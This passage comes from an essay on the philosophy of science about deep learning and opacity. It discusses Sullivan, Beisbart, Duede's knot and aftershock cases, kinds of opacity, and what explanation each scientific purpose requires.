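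| Predicts sexual orientation from dating photographs (AUC 0.91 for men, 0.83 for women) | Weak, because the cues include grooming and the conventions of dating photographs | At most, how such predictions are possible, but not the origins of sexual orientation |

Deep Patient predicted uncomplicated diabetes less well than expected. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients were tested didn't show which of them were at risk. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.

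The comparison shows that evidence about the link matters, but opacity could still be limiting what people learn from all three networks. A better test would compare a model people can follow with one they can't, where both have equally good links to the phenomenon. Schelling's model also suggests that the two problems are connected. Researchers knew what to look for in real cities because they knew the rule that moved the coins. With Deep Patient, they would first have to find out what the network relies on.

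### Beisbart's response

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, considers a simple situation. Scientists train a network without using much knowledge of the weather, and it correctly predicts a thunderstorm. To understand why the storm occurs, they would need an explanation that is at least roughly correct, and good reasons to accept it. They would also have to be able to reason with it, for example to work out what would have happened if the air had been drier. The network gives them only this argument:

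1. The measurements that went into the network are correct.
2. The atmosphere changes in the way that the network's function describes.
3. Therefore, there will be a thunderstorm.

The second premise may be true, but it contains no law, cause or mechanism. Beisbart allows that it might break down into statements that do, in which case the network would contain an explanation. But nobody can tell without knowing more about the network. A conventional weather simulation can be just as hard to follow in detail, but its programmers know it uses the equations of fluid motion because they put them there.

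Beisbart therefore agrees with Sullivan that scientists don't need to follow every calculation, and that networks can reveal connections that later help to build an explanation. If a network contains a possible explanation, scientists still need evidence that it is the actual one, which Beisbart says may count as part of link uncertainty. But Beisbart rejects the idea that a strong link is enough. Scientists could have excellent evidence that a network tracks real correlations and still have no sign that it contains anything that explains them.

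Beisbart also says, not quite fairly, that Sullivan doesn't consider explanations of how things actually happen. Sullivan discusses them and says that Deep Patient can't yet provide them. But the melanoma network supports Beisbart's main point, because a mole's appearance can explain why a doctor takes a sample but not why the cancer developed.

Scientists can sometimes learn about causes without looking inside a model. Beisbart describes Knüsel and Baumberger's study of a model of the Earth's surface temperature built from many decision trees. The model reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included human influences on the climate, which suggests that those influences are a partial cause. This conclusion requires that the model captured the relation correctly and that no cause missing from the data changed along with human influence, but it doesn't depend on the model's internal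 steps. The test doesn't show how greenhouse gases trap heat.

### Knots and earthquakes

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) separates how scientists arrive at a claim from how they justify it. An opaque network can safely suggest where to look, as long as the justification comes from elsewhere.

The best example is work on knots by Davies and colleagues (2021). In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same when the loop is bent but not cut. Some invariants are geometric, and others are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Mathematicians had suspected that the two kinds were connected but didn't know how.

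1. The researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.
2. They calculated how steeply the network's error changed with each input, and averaged the size of this slope over the training examples. Three inputs stood out: the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, called the meridional translation, and a number λ, called the longitudinal translation.
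3. Mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the "natural slope", which is the real part of λ/μ. If λ is 10 and μ is 2 + i, then λ/μ is 4 − 2i and the natural slope is 4. They conjectured a relation between this slope and the signature.
4. They constructed knots that broke the first version of the conjecture, revised it and proved the new version.

The theorem says that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot (the class to which these geometric invariants apply),

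|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol × inj⁻³

Here σ is the signature, and vol and inj are the volume and the injectivity radius, two more geometric invariants. When the right-hand side is small, the signature must be close to half the slope, or about 2 in the example.

The proof doesn't refer to the network, and nobody had to know how the network computed its predictions. If the network had pointed to the wrong inputs, the mathematicians would have wasted some time, but they wouldn't have proved a false theorem.

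However, the researchers did use some knowledge of the network, because the second step is an attribution method. Duede replies that the inputs were never hidden, and that the researchers could have found the important ones by trying different combinations. That is true, but trying combinations also shows what a network can use. The case therefore shows that scientists can make a discovery without a mechanistic explanation of the network, but not that they can make one without a functional explanation.

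Duede's other case is a network that predicted where aftershocks would follow large earthquakes. Its AUC was 0.85, against 0.583 for the best existing theory. Geophysicists compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three, all related to stress in the rock, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. None of the three was an input or output of the network, so there is no particular reason to think that the network represents them. A quantity that matches a network's predictions could also match its mistakes. As Duede says, the improved theory is what needs justifying, and the evidence for it has to come from earthquakes.

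Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a proof settles whether a conjecture is true, wherever it came from. Sometimes the network's output is itself the finding, such as a predicted protein structure. Duede thinks that in such cases scientists usually need access to the network's reasoning, and that a record of past success doesn't meet most disciplines' standards.

### Different kinds of opacity

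People who call a network opaque can mean several things. Boge, whose work Beisbart discusses, separates "what-opacity" from "how-opacity". Other philosophers distinguish inference-opacity from training-opacity. Duede explains that Creel describes three kinds of transparency, any of which a network can lack.

| What is missing | What people don't know | Example for a jet classifier |
|---|---|---|
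| What-opacity | What the network learned from the data | Whether it relies on the jet's mass |
| How-opacity | How training changes the network's function | Why more training made it sensitive to faint particles |
| Inference-opacity | Why the trained network gives a certain output for a certain input | Why it classifies a jet as a top-quark jet |
| Training-opacity | How the training data led to the final weights | Which jets gave a weight its value |
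| Algorithmic transparency | What procedure turns inputs into outputs | The steps from the particles to the score |
| Structural transparency | How the weights carry out that procedure | Which attention heads perform which step |
| Run transparency | What happened when a computer ran the program on a particular occasion | Whether a hardware fault changed a score |

The name "how-opacity" is misleading here, because how-opacity concerns how training alters the network, not how the trained network computes an answer. Data planing, which tests for quantities such as mass, could remove much of the what-opacity without revealing the network's internal steps. Inference-opacity covers both what a trained network uses and how it uses it. Creel's algorithmic and structural transparency together come closest to a mechanistic explanation.

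These kinds of opacity can occur separately. A decision tree with a million branches is too large for anyone to take in, even if a simple rule determines each branch from the training data. A model with two weights may be easy to read even though nobody can explain how thousands of examples, in a random order, produced the weights' exact values.

What-opacity could leave scientists unable to explain what they discover. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, cites Boge's point that scientists often can't express in meaningful human concepts what a network relies on. Suppose a network searches unlabelled collider data and picks out a group of unusual collisions. Physicists might confirm that the collisions are real but have no theory that predicts them and no suitable quantity to test for with data planing. The collisions would be hardest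 to explain if the explanation needed a new concept, as the behaviour of atoms once did.

Physicists found particles they couldn't explain long before they used deep networks, so the problem isn't entirely new. With a network, people may also not know what the unusual cases have in common. The knot theorists avoided this difficulty because every input to their network was a quantity they already understood.

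### Representation and understanding

A street map represents a city because people know what its lines and symbols stand for and can reason from the map to the streets. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval argues that general-purpose networks don't usually represent their subjects this way, because scientists use their predictions without giving their parts any meaning. Linear probes and activation patching can show that a network uses information about some property, but Kieval points out that they mainly explain the network and don't necessarily give people a representation they can use to draw conclusions about the world.

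Kieval's partial remedy is to design a network's architecture around what scientists know. AlphaFold 2, for example, includes operations based on the triangle inequality. If one amino acid is 5 Å from a second, and the second is 4 Å from a third, the first and third can't be more than 9 Å apart. Kieval thinks such constraints give scientists some reason to expect that a network has learned patterns that hold beyond its training data.

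The reason is fairly weak. AlphaFold 3 also has an architecture designed for molecules, but it still placed ATP in pockets that mutations had ruined. A structure can satisfy the triangle inequality even when the drug is in the wrong place.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) asks whether a network can itself understand something. Freeborn's definition of understanding, which is meant to apply to machines as well as people, requires an internal model that captures real regularities, a stable correspondence between that model and the subject, and reliable predictions. A transformer that has learned modular addition qualifies once it can add pairs of numbers that were not in its training data.

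Freeborn expects most networks to have only a "fractured" understanding. Their internal quantities often don't match the natural ones, and they tend to rely on many local solutions instead of a few general principles. Even if networks can understand, as Freeborn argues, their users may not. The transformer could add correctly for years before anyone worked out that it was using waves.

### What each purpose requires

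For predictions within tested conditions, scientists need a record of accuracy on cases like the new ones, not a functional or mechanistic explanation. Duede's standard seems too strict here, since a weather service can compare every forecast with the weather that followed. The tests must include the cases that matter, because a model with good average accuracy can still forecast rare storms poorly. Knowing which inputs a model uses still helps, for instance when an instrument fails.

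Extrapolation is more demanding, because models that use the same inputs and agree on every tested case can still disagree on a new one, as the two procedures for multiplying do. Knowing a model's internal steps can show where its calculation will fail, but not whether the same pattern continues to hold in nature. A network that applied Newton's law of gravity perfectly would still get Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, because the law itself is slightly wrong there. Scientists who extrapolate therefore also need evidence about the phenomenon, which is the strongest part of Sullivan's argument.

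A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has little to do with the phenomenon. Detecting one mostly requires knowing what the model uses. According to Ratti, to keep control of their tools, scientists must be able to establish that a tool meets their discipline's standards ("tracking") and to follow how it reaches its results ("tracing"). A network that diagnoses cancer from non-medical marks on an image fails the tracking condition.

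If researchers suspect a particular shortcut, they can change the cue it relies on and see whether the output changes. They can also remove the information that ought to matter and see whether the output stays the same, as the binding-site tests did. Neither test requires knowing the network's internal steps. Knowing them becomes more useful when nobody has guessed the cue, or when researchers want to remove a shortcut without retraining the network, as in the repair of the jet model that was too sensitive to a single faint photon.

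A mechanistic explanation of a model seems most valuable when the goal is to learn about nature, but even then it can turn out to be worthless. Freeborn trained two models on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first takes a date and returns the planet's position in the sky. It has learned a curve for each coordinate, made of straight segments, and it reproduces the observations well. A complete account of its internal steps would explain how the network builds the segments and which dates each one covers. The account wouldn't include an orbit or the Sun, so someone could understand the model completely without learning anything about why Mars moves as it does.

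The second model assumes that Mars follows an ellipse around the Sun, and training only adjusts the details. Training gave an eccentricity (a measure of how far the ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. This model is more informative than the first, but its ellipse came from Kepler. Beisbart calls a similar case, the network that yielded Newton's law of gravity, "explanation in, explanation out". The ellipse also describes the path but not its cause. By Rowan and Doostan's definition, it became interpretable only when Newton derived it from more basic principles.

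A functional explanation can be more useful for this purpose than a mechanistic one. It was for the knot theorists, who learned which three numbers to study. A mechanistic explanation could help in the same way if it revealed an intermediate quantity that nobody had thought of.
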